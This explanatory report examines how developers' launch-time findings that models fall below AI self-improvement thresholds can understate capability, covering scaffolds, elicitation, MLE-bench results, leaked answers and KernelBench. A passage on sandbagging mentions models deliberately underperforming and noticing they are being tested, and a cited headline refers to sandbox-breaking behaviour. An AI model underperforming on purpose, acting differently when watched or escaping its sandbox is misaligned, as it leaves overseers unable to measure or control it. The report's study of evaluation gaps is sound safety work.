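# Later re-evaluations that found AI models better at machine learning research and engineering than launch reports had shown

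## What do developers test at launch, and what does a negative finding claim?

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a technical document with each new release, which most call a system card, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. The largest developers also have written safety policies that name levels of ability, called thresholds, that would make a model more dangerous, and set out the precautions they would then take. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a threshold, stronger safeguards follow.

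Some thresholds concern a model's ability to do AI research. A model that could do the work of the people who build AI models could speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI progress might otherwise outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. A developer makes a launch-time negative finding when it states at release that a new model falls short of such a threshold.

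Other researchers have since got better results from some of the same models in data science competitions, in programming GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and in reproducing published research. Whether those results undermine the earlier findings depends on what the findings claimed and how the developers reached them.

### Models, scaffolds and elicitation

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To carry out research, it needs software that runs the commands it writes, returns the output to the model, keeps notes and starts a new attempt when one fails. This software is called a scaffold, or often a harness.

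The same model can score quite differently in different scaffolds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported running OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model scored 57.5% in the Terminus-2 scaffold and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. The budget also affects scores. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on the same benchmark at its low effort setting, where it wrote 40% less text, and 65.4% at its maximum.

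Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Methods include asking the model to reason step by step, taking the best of several attempts, building better tools and training the model further on the type of task being tested, but some are almost trivial. When Anthropic tested the later Claude Opus 5 on a software exploitation benchmark, one version of the scaffold sent a message to keep trying whenever the model gave up early. With that message, the average number of goals reached rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

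Under-elicitation is testing that fails to bring out all that a model can do, and developers have admitted to conditions that can cause it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling (keeping the best of N attempts) and step-by-step reasoning. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track the gaps. Almost two years later, writing about biology, Anthropic still described getting the most out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.

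### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A test score shows that an AI model can do at least that well, but it doesn't rule out a better result. Similarly, a runner who finishes a mile in five minutes might be able to run it in four and a half.

Write S for the score that a developer measured in one set-up, and C for the best score that the same model could reach with any scaffold, prompt and budget that someone might realistically use. Leaving aside luck, grading errors and leakage (test answers finding their way to the model), S can't exceed C. The measured score is a lower bound on ability. A negative finding, however, is a claim about C: it has to lie below some level T. A low S does not establish that. The developer also needs a limit, g, on how far better elicitation could raise the score, and the finding follows only if

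S + g < T.

Nobody can try every scaffold, so launch tests can miss capabilities that a model has. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound and warns that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that its testers did not see. It also concludes that the model has no "plausible chance" of reaching the threshold for AI self-improvement. These statements are compatible only if one also judges that better elicitation would not bring the model up to the threshold.

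Anthropic's original 2023 policy tried to quantify this margin by devoting 1% of computing power to elicitation and keeping a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company replaced those figures with general requirements, such as matching the effort it expected from potential adversaries. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

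No developer defines its threshold in benchmark points. The definitions describe the effect a model would have on a research organisation, so developers need an argument to connect benchmark results to the threshold. The usual one is the "rule-out" test, in which developers pick tasks that any model beyond the threshold would surely manage and treat failure as evidence that the model has not reached it. Success shows little, because a model can pass every such task and still be a poor researcher. All the useful information therefore comes from failures, but a failure caused by a weak scaffold looks exactly like one caused by a weak model.

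A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of this in Opus 5. Sandbagging is harder to dismiss when models notice that they are being tested. Anthropic observed that its November 2026 models said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

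### The thresholds and their changing wording

In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The level above High, Critical, covers fully automated AI research. The first edition, from December 2023, had no separate category for self-improvement and covered such abilities under "model autonomy".

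The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine learning research and development. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it could take over all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Under Anthropic's current definition, in effect since July 8, 2026, there are two ways to reach the threshold. The first is substitution, meaning that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect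 and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

"Double" here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Because growth multiplies, two such years in one would make it grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is a lesser change, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

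The company has rewritten this threshold several times:

| Date | Anthropic's wording for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels with separate safeguards |
| February 2026 | A general rewrite, with a test of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
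| April 2026 | A clarification that the doubling refers to AI's aggregate capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | An exclusion: a constant or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools |

Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Under the July change, a model could greatly increase its developer's research output and the developer could still correctly report a "no", so long as other factors slowed progress by as much. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend would not indicate.

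The substitution test has also changed a lot. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the test was still whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could fully automate that job with current or near-future scaffolds, and none thought so. But some of them thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold would already make it possible, and Anthropic supported their view by citing an experimental scaffold that had more than doubled the model's result on one automated test. The company wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult". Five months later, it was asking whether a model could replace its whole research staff. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both received a "no", but to different questions, so reading the two answers as a continuous record is misleading.

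### How OpenAI reached its finding for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. For the self-improvement category, the company tested the model on six evaluations:

- SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported problems in open-source software projects.
- OpenAI PRs: reproducing code changes that OpenAI's own employees had made.
- MLE-bench: entering past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle.
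- SWE-Lancer: completing software jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do.
- PaperBench: reproducing the results of published machine learning papers from scratch.
- OpenAI-Proof Q&A: diagnosing research and engineering problems that had held up OpenAI's own projects.

OpenAI found modest improvement over its earlier models and concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High. It ruled this out by reasoning that an assistant as good as a mid-career research engineer would do well on work like this, and GPT-5 did not do well enough. Each step is sensible, but the threshold concerns the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers when all of them can use it, and none of the six tests measures that effect.

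OpenAI also sold a more powerful setting of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking-pro, which spends extra computing power on parallel attempts at a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered results for the ordinary version strong proxies. This assumption about g affects how much confidence the finding deserves, and later experiments with larger budgets can test it.

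The other decision concerns the burden of proof. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its definition of High in biology and chemistry, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It did not take that precaution for self-improvement, so a reader may fairly take its negative finding there as a positive claim that the model was below the High threshold, which later evidence could contradict.

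Four of the six evaluations (SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, SWE-Lancer and PaperBench) have public versions that anyone with enough money can run. The other two are built from OpenAI's internal work and have no public version, although they come closest to the research that the threshold describes. Outside re-evaluations have therefore concentrated on the four that are easier to access.

### The most recent findings

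In March 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching High, which is a stronger claim than saying it had not reached High. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025, now a year ago, that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's levels for machine learning research. Anthropic has published more often, and its reasoning has changed the most.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, well below the level of its human engineers. Claude Opus 5 followed in July and beat the top human-performance marks on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks. It missed the mark on a forecasting task, where its error was 5.68, above the required 5.3, and on a compiler-writing task, where it passed 80.91% of the complex tests but needed 90%. Anthropic stated that the suite therefore no longer gave evidence of the model falling short,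 and that its finding did not rely on the suite.

Anthropic based its negative finding on other evidence. Employees who had used an early version of Opus 5 extensively in their daily work did not think it was close to replacing research staff, especially senior staff. To assess acceleration, the company used an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well inside the margin of error. Anthropic also looked at internal productivity measures, but publishes little about them for competitive reasons. It interpreted them as showing a real speed-up, mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement, but no sustained doubling of progress. Finally, it argued that a big jump in ability would have led to a jump in internal use, and it saw none.

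In some respects, hundreds of hours of use by staff who want the model to succeed, with the company's own tools, are better elicitation than a benchmark run, because they will uncover abilities that a fixed scaffold misses. But the results depend on how quickly staff learn to use a new model, and nobody outside the company can repeat the process. Relying on staff use also makes a finding harder to challenge with a later re-evaluation. A much higher score on a public benchmark would have weakened the evidence for GPT-5's finding, but it would do little to weaken the finding for Opus 5, because Anthropic had already conceded that high scores on such tasks were compatible with a negative finding.

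The latest case is Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. Anthropic again judged that using the model did not double the company's progress. The commentator thezvi rejected this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing Anthropic's own figures. Its central estimate was a 1.88-fold rate of progress, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations came out at two or more. Thezvi argued that if the threshold is two, Anthropic cannot use these figures to rule out that the model exceeds it.

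This argument is right about upper bounds. A central estimate just under the threshold supports "probably not", and a policy that is cautious about uncertainty would need more than that. But this doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's definition also requires that automation plausibly explain the doubling and that the trend point to further acceleration.

Anthropic later determined that it had met the threshold, while still holding that none of its released models had crossed it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in its registration documents. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an amended filing in which Anthropic expected that it might soon reach the threshold and had identified no current model as past it. Anthropic reported that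 it had met the threshold in a further amendment, which FutureSearch dates to November 10, 2026. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows for this.

### Reruns, regrades and newer models

Scores that seem to correct a launch report come about in different ways, and they don't all count against the old finding.

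A rerun tests the unchanged model with a new scaffold or a larger budget. If the score rises, the launch score understated C, and the developer should have allowed for a gap at least as large as the rise. Suppose a developer measured 20 on a test with a rule-out mark of 60. A rerun score of 45 would still support the "no", but with less than half the original margin. If the rerun scored 65, the test would no longer support the "no". Neither score would show that the model has crossed the threshold, because the test is only a proxy for it.

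A regrade scores a model's existing outputs again, perhaps with a corrected answer key or after a check for leakage. This can raise or lower a score, and it can show that a change in scores had nothing to do with the model. In the GPT-5.4 card's discussion of monitoring a model's reasoning, OpenAI reviewed the samples behind a fall in one score and concluded that much of the fall probably came from a mismatch between two automatic graders.

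Only reruns and regrades bear directly on an old finding. A newer model's score on an old test shows progress between models. On Anthropic's compiler task, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70.4% of the complex tests and Opus 5 passed 80.91%. The higher score gives no reason to think that anyone under-tested Opus 4.7, or that a negative finding about it was wrong when Anthropic made it.

Research groups often combine these types by publishing a new scaffold with results from the newest model, so the headline gain over the launch score mixes the two effects. Separating them requires a same-model comparison, meaning two results from one unchanged model that differ only in scaffold, budget or grading. Results listed under the same model name may still come from different versions of the model. OpenAI notes that the scores its system cards list for older models come from the latest versions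 of those models and may differ slightly from the values published at launch.

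## How much better did released models do in Kaggle competitions?

On Kaggle, organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and people compete to build the model that predicts best. In October 2024, OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 finished Kaggle competitions, and OpenAI hosts a public leaderboard of results. Outside groups have entered OpenAI's models using their own scaffolds, often with much higher scores than OpenAI had reported.

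### How MLE-bench works

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) contains 75 Kaggle competitions, with tasks ranging from identifying dog breeds in photographs to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions, removed the ones that Kaggle vets less strictly and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the 75 as low complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time to train the model. They rated 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

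For each competition, the agent gets the description, the data, a computer with one 24 GB GPU, and 24 hours. It must submit a file of predictions for examples whose answers it hasn't seen. Kaggle often keeps the true answers private. In those cases, Chan and colleagues set aside part of the published training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. The agent can check that its file has the right format but can't see its score. It must train a model to make the predictions instead of filling them in from memory, and it may not look up other people's solutions.

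The grading program then places the entry in the final ranking of the human competitors and applies Kaggle's rules for medals, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 |

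The main result is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have won at least bronze, usually averaged over three runs. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, because only nine people had won medals in that many Kaggle competitions when Chan and colleagues checked. But agents have an advantage over the original competitors, since many of the competitions are years old and better techniques have appeared since then.

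### How AIDE searches for a solution

The best scaffold in the original experiments was AIDE, which the company Weco AI built for Kaggle-style problems. AIDE searches through a tree of programs, each a complete attempt that trains a model and writes out predictions. It works like this:

1. AIDE asks the language model for several different first drafts.
2. It runs each draft. The program tests itself on some training data that it has held back, and a language model reads the output and either records the score or marks the program as broken. In OpenAI's runs this reader was always GPT-4o, whichever model was writing the code.
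3. If a program is broken, AIDE shows the model the code and the error and asks for a repair, which becomes a new branch of the tree. OpenAI set AIDE to repair broken programs before improving working ones, with up to 20 repairs in a row.
4. When nothing needs repair, AIDE picks the working program with the best score and asks the model to improve it. The improved version is also a new branch.
5. AIDE continues until it has used up its 24 hours or written 500 programs, and then submits the predictions of the program that scored best on the held-back data.

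With AIDE, the model can't decide that it has finished, but it can with OpenHands and MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds that Chan and colleagues also tried. Agents using those two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, even though they were instructed to keep improving their work for the full 24 hours. The MLAB agent also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

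These differences already had a large effect in the benchmark's first paper, where GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of competitions with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE, even after the researchers had fixed the most obvious faults in all three. The same model scored about ten times higher with AIDE than with MLAB, so someone who had tested it only with MLAB would have concluded that it could hardly win a medal.

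### What more attempts and more time added

OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, scored highest in the paper. With AIDE, it won medals in 16.9% of the 75 competitions, or about 13. Just over half of the medals were gold (9.4% of competitions), and the rest were silver (4.1%) and bronze (3.4%).

Chan and colleagues then calculated how often the model would win at least one medal if it had several attempts at each competition. Suppose it makes n attempts at a competition and c of them win a medal. The chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a winner is

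pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score for the benchmark is the average of this over all competitions. For example, if o1-preview won a medal in 2 of its 16 attempts at one competition, that competition would contribute 12.5% to the score for a single attempt, but 77% to the score for eight.

o1-preview's medal rate roughly doubled, from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If the model had had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have won at least one medal in 77% of them. The actual rate was less than half that because the model's successes were concentrated in certain competitions and it kept failing at most of the rest.

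The 34.1% is also more than a real competitor could expect from eight attempts, because it counts a competition as won if any of the attempts wins. A competitor has to choose an entry without knowing the test scores. In a longer experiment, the number of medals sometimes fell over time because AIDE had replaced a winning program with one that only looked better on the held-back data. The result for eight attempts therefore doesn't show that the model could recognise the winning programs it wrote for about a third of the competitions.

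In that longer experiment, GPT-4o had 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and could write ten times as many programs. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Six separate 24-hour attempts did better, at 17.0%, again assuming the best attempt was always selected. That was about the same as o1-preview's rate with one attempt.

Adding GPUs made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. When the researchers read several logs from the runs with two GPUs, they found no sign that the agent had tried to use the extra one.

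### The same model in different scaffolds

The leaderboard has the cleanest comparison for o1-preview. OpenAI's entry with AIDE scored 17.1%, slightly different from the paper's figure. In May 2025, R&D-Agent, a scaffold from Microsoft researchers, scored 22.4% with the same model and the same 24-hour limit. R&D-Agent uses one agent to propose ideas and another to write and debug the code. The 5.3-point difference is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

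The average number of medals rose from about 13 to 17 out of a possible 75. Easy competitions accounted for most of the increase, with their average rising from 7.9 to 10.6. The average rose from 1.8 to 2.8 in the hard competitions and barely changed in the 38 medium ones, from 3.2 to 3.4. The better scaffold therefore mainly turned near misses into medals in competitions that were already within the model's range.

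The comparison has one small flaw: AIDE used GPT-4o to read the programs' output, so o1-preview did not do all the work. Other pairs on the leaderboard have larger flaws but show similar or bigger gains:

| Model | Lower result | Higher result | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, 24 hours: 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 24 hours: 22.4% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, 12 hours: 29.3% | InternAgent, 12 hours: 36.4% | 7.1 |
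| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | PiEvolve, 12 hours: 52.0% | PiEvolve, 24 hours: 61.3% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, 24 hours: 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 24 hours: 59.6% | 16.0 |

PiEvolve also uses GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini for some of its parts. The names "DeepSeek-R1" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" may each cover more than one version of a model. The code for both versions of Famou-Agent is also private, so outsiders can't check what changed between October and December 2025. Still, if the model was the same, the new version of the Famou-Agent scaffold added 12 medals.

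Newer models have mattered at least as much as better scaffolds. R&D-Agent's score rose from 22.4% to 35.1% when its team switched from o1-preview to GPT-5, even though they also halved the time to 12 hours. The new score was 18 points higher than that of AIDE running o1-preview. Of those points, 5.3 came from the scaffold alone and 12.7 came with the newer model. Some of the 12.7 may also be due to the scaffold, which the team had four months to improve between the two entries.

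### GPT-5: 9% or 35%?

For GPT-5's launch on August 7, 2025, OpenAI used 30 of the 75 competitions. It picked ones it considered especially interesting and diverse from those under 50 GB and under 10 hours, but didn't specify what the 10 hours measured. The best score it reported was 9%, by ChatGPT agent, which it had released the month before. GPT-5 therefore scored no higher than 9%, which is at most about three medals in 30 competitions.

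Within two months, outside groups had posted much higher scores for GPT-5 on the full set. R&D-Agent posted 35.1% on September 26, and a group named Operand reached 39.6% on October 6, with light help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Neither group had simply used more compute on each step. R&D-Agent ran for 12 hours to OpenAI's 24, and Operand ran GPT-5 at a low effort setting, whereas OpenAI had tested it at the highest verbosity it was trained for. Operand's figure may be too low, because the leaderboard counts its missing results as failures.

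The percentages cover different sets of competitions, so they don't show that OpenAI missed three-quarters of what the model could do. R&D-Agent's 35.1% of 75 competitions is about 26 medals, and Operand won 30. OpenAI left out 45 competitions, and all of either scaffold's medals could have come from those. In that case, the outside scaffolds would have scored zero on OpenAI's subset, which is no improvement. But all 26 of R&D-Agent's medals could also have come from OpenAI's 30 competitions, for a score of 87%.

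Neither extreme is likely. If OpenAI had picked its 30 competitions at random, they would contain about 10 of R&D-Agent's 26 medals, a medal rate of 35%. The chance of three or fewer would be about 1 in 5,500. But OpenAI did not pick at random, and "interesting" competitions may well be harder than average.

The leaderboard's breakdown by difficulty helps to test that explanation. About 15 of R&D-Agent's medals with GPT-5 came from easy competitions, 8 from medium ones and 3 from hard ones. If OpenAI had left out all 22 easy competitions and picked 30 of the other 53 at random, R&D-Agent would still have won medals in about 21% of them, more than twice the best score in OpenAI's report. For that figure to fall to 9%, OpenAI would also have had to leave out many of the harder competitions in which R&D-Agent later won medals. That could happen if, for instance, it preferred unusual problems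 that agents handle badly.

OpenAI's earlier results also suggest that something other than GPT-5's ability held the score down. In October 2024, o1-preview with AIDE won medals in 16.9% of all 75 competitions. Ten months later, the best of OpenAI's much stronger models won medals in 9% of the 30-competition subset. Either the subset is a lot harder than the full set, or OpenAI's new set-up got less out of its models than AIDE had, or both. OpenAI did not name the scaffold it used, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

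Nearly all the information needed to settle this is public. Groups that enter the leaderboard submit grading reports with their result for each competition, and both GPT-5 entries have them. With a list of OpenAI's 30 competitions, anyone could count how many R&D-Agent won. But OpenAI's system cards from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 give only the criteria for selecting the competitions and, in some cards, one example, which involves identifying chemicals from pictures of molecules. The best estimate is that GPT-5 could have done considerably better than OpenAI's test showed, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much better without the list.

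Even an exact figure wouldn't settle whether the finding was wrong, because OpenAI set no MLE-bench score for its High threshold, so there is nothing to compare 35% with. Chan and colleagues also point out that Kaggle competitions have a clear problem, clean data and a fixed measure of success. Real AI research often involves working out what the problem is and how to measure progress.

### OpenAI's later scores on the 30 competitions

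OpenAI kept using the subset, which it came to call MLE-bench-30. It usually described the results by comparing models:

| Model | Launch | Result on the 30 competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No higher than ChatGPT agent's 9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Highest of OpenAI's models so far |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | About the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Above GPT-5, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
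| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Much better than earlier models; apparently 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 37% |

The last two percentages come from thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, which reported a rise from 23% to 37%, or from 7 medals to 11. These scores belong to newer models, but they show that AI agents can win medals in some of the 30 competitions, which makes it harder to attribute the whole GPT-5 gap to the subset's difficulty.

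Progress between models was uneven. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than a model released a month before it, as OpenAI noted in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). With only 30 competitions, one medal changes the score by 3.3 points, so small differences mean little. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.3-Codex in the GPT-5.4 results because of problems with its testing infrastructure.

OpenAI's conclusions did not change as the scores rose. In December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* ruled out High for GPT-5.2 after the company tried several scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", with the same caveat about untried scaffolds that it later gave for GPT-5.4. A month earlier, a scaffold named Thesis had reached 48.4% on the full benchmark with GPT-5-Codex, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI based its finding on its own runs and did not discuss such results, although they were on its own leaderboard.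 Discussing them could have shown readers how large a gain from better scaffolds the company was allowing for.

GPT-5.5's medal rate on the subset was about four times the best score at GPT-5's launch, but OpenAI still judged the model to be below High. Thezvi agreed, though he called the threshold "ludicrously high". OpenAI evidently gave more weight to its other tests than to Kaggle medals. In those tests, the model was only slightly better at reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes and not significantly better at debugging the company's research experiments.

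### Leaked answers and other errors

Some of the medals on the leaderboard may not reflect any skill in machine learning. The benchmark's maintainers have listed problems in 11 of the 75 competitions. In four, the files that the agent receives give away the test answers:

- Random Acts of Pizza asks which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but one column names the person who gave the pizza.
- In a gesture-recognition competition, the test files contain the correct labels.
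- In a competition on locating smartphones precisely, a log file makes a perfect score trivial.
- In a competition on finding structures in kidney images, extra files make a nearly perfect score trivial.

The other seven have different faults. In three, the top score is almost the same as the median, so a tiny improvement can turn an average entry into a medal winner. In a speech-recognition competition, the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data. The remaining problems include missing data and missing columns in a sample file, which could lower an agent's score rather than raise it.

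The maintainers have put off the repairs until a second version of the benchmark, because fixing the competitions now would make new results incomparable with old ones. In the meantime, one can work out the most that the four leaks could have contributed. The table assumes that each agent won all four of those competitions in every run, then removes them and recalculates the medal rate for the other 71:

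| Entry | Reported | Without the four leaked competitions, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 22.4% | 18.0% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 35.1% | 31.5% |
| Operand, mainly GPT-5 | 39.6% | 36.2% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Disarray, four models | 77.8% | 76.5% |

Leakage therefore can't explain GPT-5's high scores. It could matter more for the o1-preview comparison, where R&D-Agent leads AIDE by only about four medals and four competitions have leaks. If R&D-Agent had exploited every leak and AIDE none, leaks would account for the lead. That is unlikely, because R&D-Agent gained 2.7 medals in the easy competitions, and only one of those, the pizza competition, has a leak. The three competitions with crowded rankings are also in the easy group, so some of the gain may come from very small improvements that were just enough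 to earn a medal.

Disarray has held the top place since February 3, 2026, with 77.8%, or about 58 medals. OpenAI marks it as an entry whose developers said their agent used leaked answers. Removing the four leaked competitions barely lowers its score. If we remove all 11 faulty competitions and assume it won a medal in each, it still has medals in 74% of the rest. Its 12-medal lead over MLEvolve is too large for the known leaks to explain, but there may be leaks that nobody has reported, and Disarray's code is private.

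Disarray's result is also weak evidence about any single model's launch report, because Disarray combines Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High less than two months earlier. People reached 77.8% by building a system with that model and three others, but the leaderboard has no entry for GPT-5.2-Codex alone to compare it with.

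The latest entry on the leaderboard, MLEvolve from February 14, 2026, matched PiEvolve's 61.3% in half the time, and its code is public. A few days earlier, LoongFlow had reached 62.7% with Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, though its developers also reported using leaked answers. The leaderboard has no results for models released later in 2026.

The models may also have read about these competitions during training, since winners often publish their methods, and this is harder to measure than leakage. Chan and colleagues tested for it with GPT-4o by rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. The medal rate hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. GPT-4o also did no better in competitions whose web pages it seemed to know well. Chan and colleagues did not claim that these results would hold for later models, which have had more chances to learn the winning methods.

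The developers of a scaffold may also adapt it to the test. MLE-bench includes seven extra competitions for trying out scaffolds, but the 75 that count are also public, and anyone can grade an entry on their own computer. If a group adjusts its scaffold after seeing those grades, its score will partly reflect the adjustments, and the scaffold might do worse in new competitions. OpenAI's launch tests, by contrast, may have involved too little adjustment. GPT-5's true ability in a new Kaggle competition is probably between OpenAI's result and the leaderboard's.

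## How much faster was the GPU code that the same models wrote with more effort?

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. An AI model repeats a limited set of these operations, so a faster kernel lets a developer train the same model with less computing power, or a larger model with the same amount. Kernels are also easy to grade, because a computer can check that a new kernel gives the same answers as the old code and time both. The first tasks discussed here are also public, unlike OpenAI's list of 30 Kaggle competitions.

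METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. A footnote suggests tens of billions, on the grounds that good kernels often cut the cost of a data centre by 30%. Writing such kernels is slow and needs rare skills. FlashAttention, a kernel for the operation that lets language models relate the words of a text to one another, appeared in 2022, five years after the model design it speeds up. Its second version used NVIDIA's H100 chip 47% less efficiently than it did the older A100, and engineers had to write a new algorithm for the H100.

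### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, tested whether language models could do this work. Each of their 250 tasks starts with a working program in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. The model must write a faster program that does the same thing. The tasks come in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. PyTorch already runs expert-written kernels for many of these, so they are hard to beat.
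- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations.
- Level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

Much of the possible gain in Level 2 comes from fusion. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, and PyTorch usually writes the result of each operation to slow memory and reads it back for the next. A fused kernel combines several operations and avoids these intermediate writes and reads. In one task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling into a single kernel that ran about three times as fast, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page. Other gains come from simple mathematics. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales the rows of the other matrix, and several models used this to write kernels more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch's.

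The grading program runs the old and new code on five sets of random inputs and accepts the new code if the outputs agree to within about 0.01. It then times both. The score is

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks).

With p = 1, this is the share of tasks in which the model made the code faster by any amount while keeping its outputs correct. A kernel that is 1% faster counts as much as one that is ten times faster.

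### The original finding: under 20%

In the main experiment, each model saw one worked example, a program that adds numbers, and then had one attempt at each task. It could not compile or run its code. The table shows the share of tasks in which the result beat PyTorch. The last column is the average of the three levels, weighted by their number of tasks.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 250 tasks |
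|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ten turns with feedback | 43% | 72% | 18% | 49.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that even the best models matched PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. Most failures were due to incorrect code. More than 70% of the kernels from ordinary models were wrong, as were up to 55% of those from o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering.

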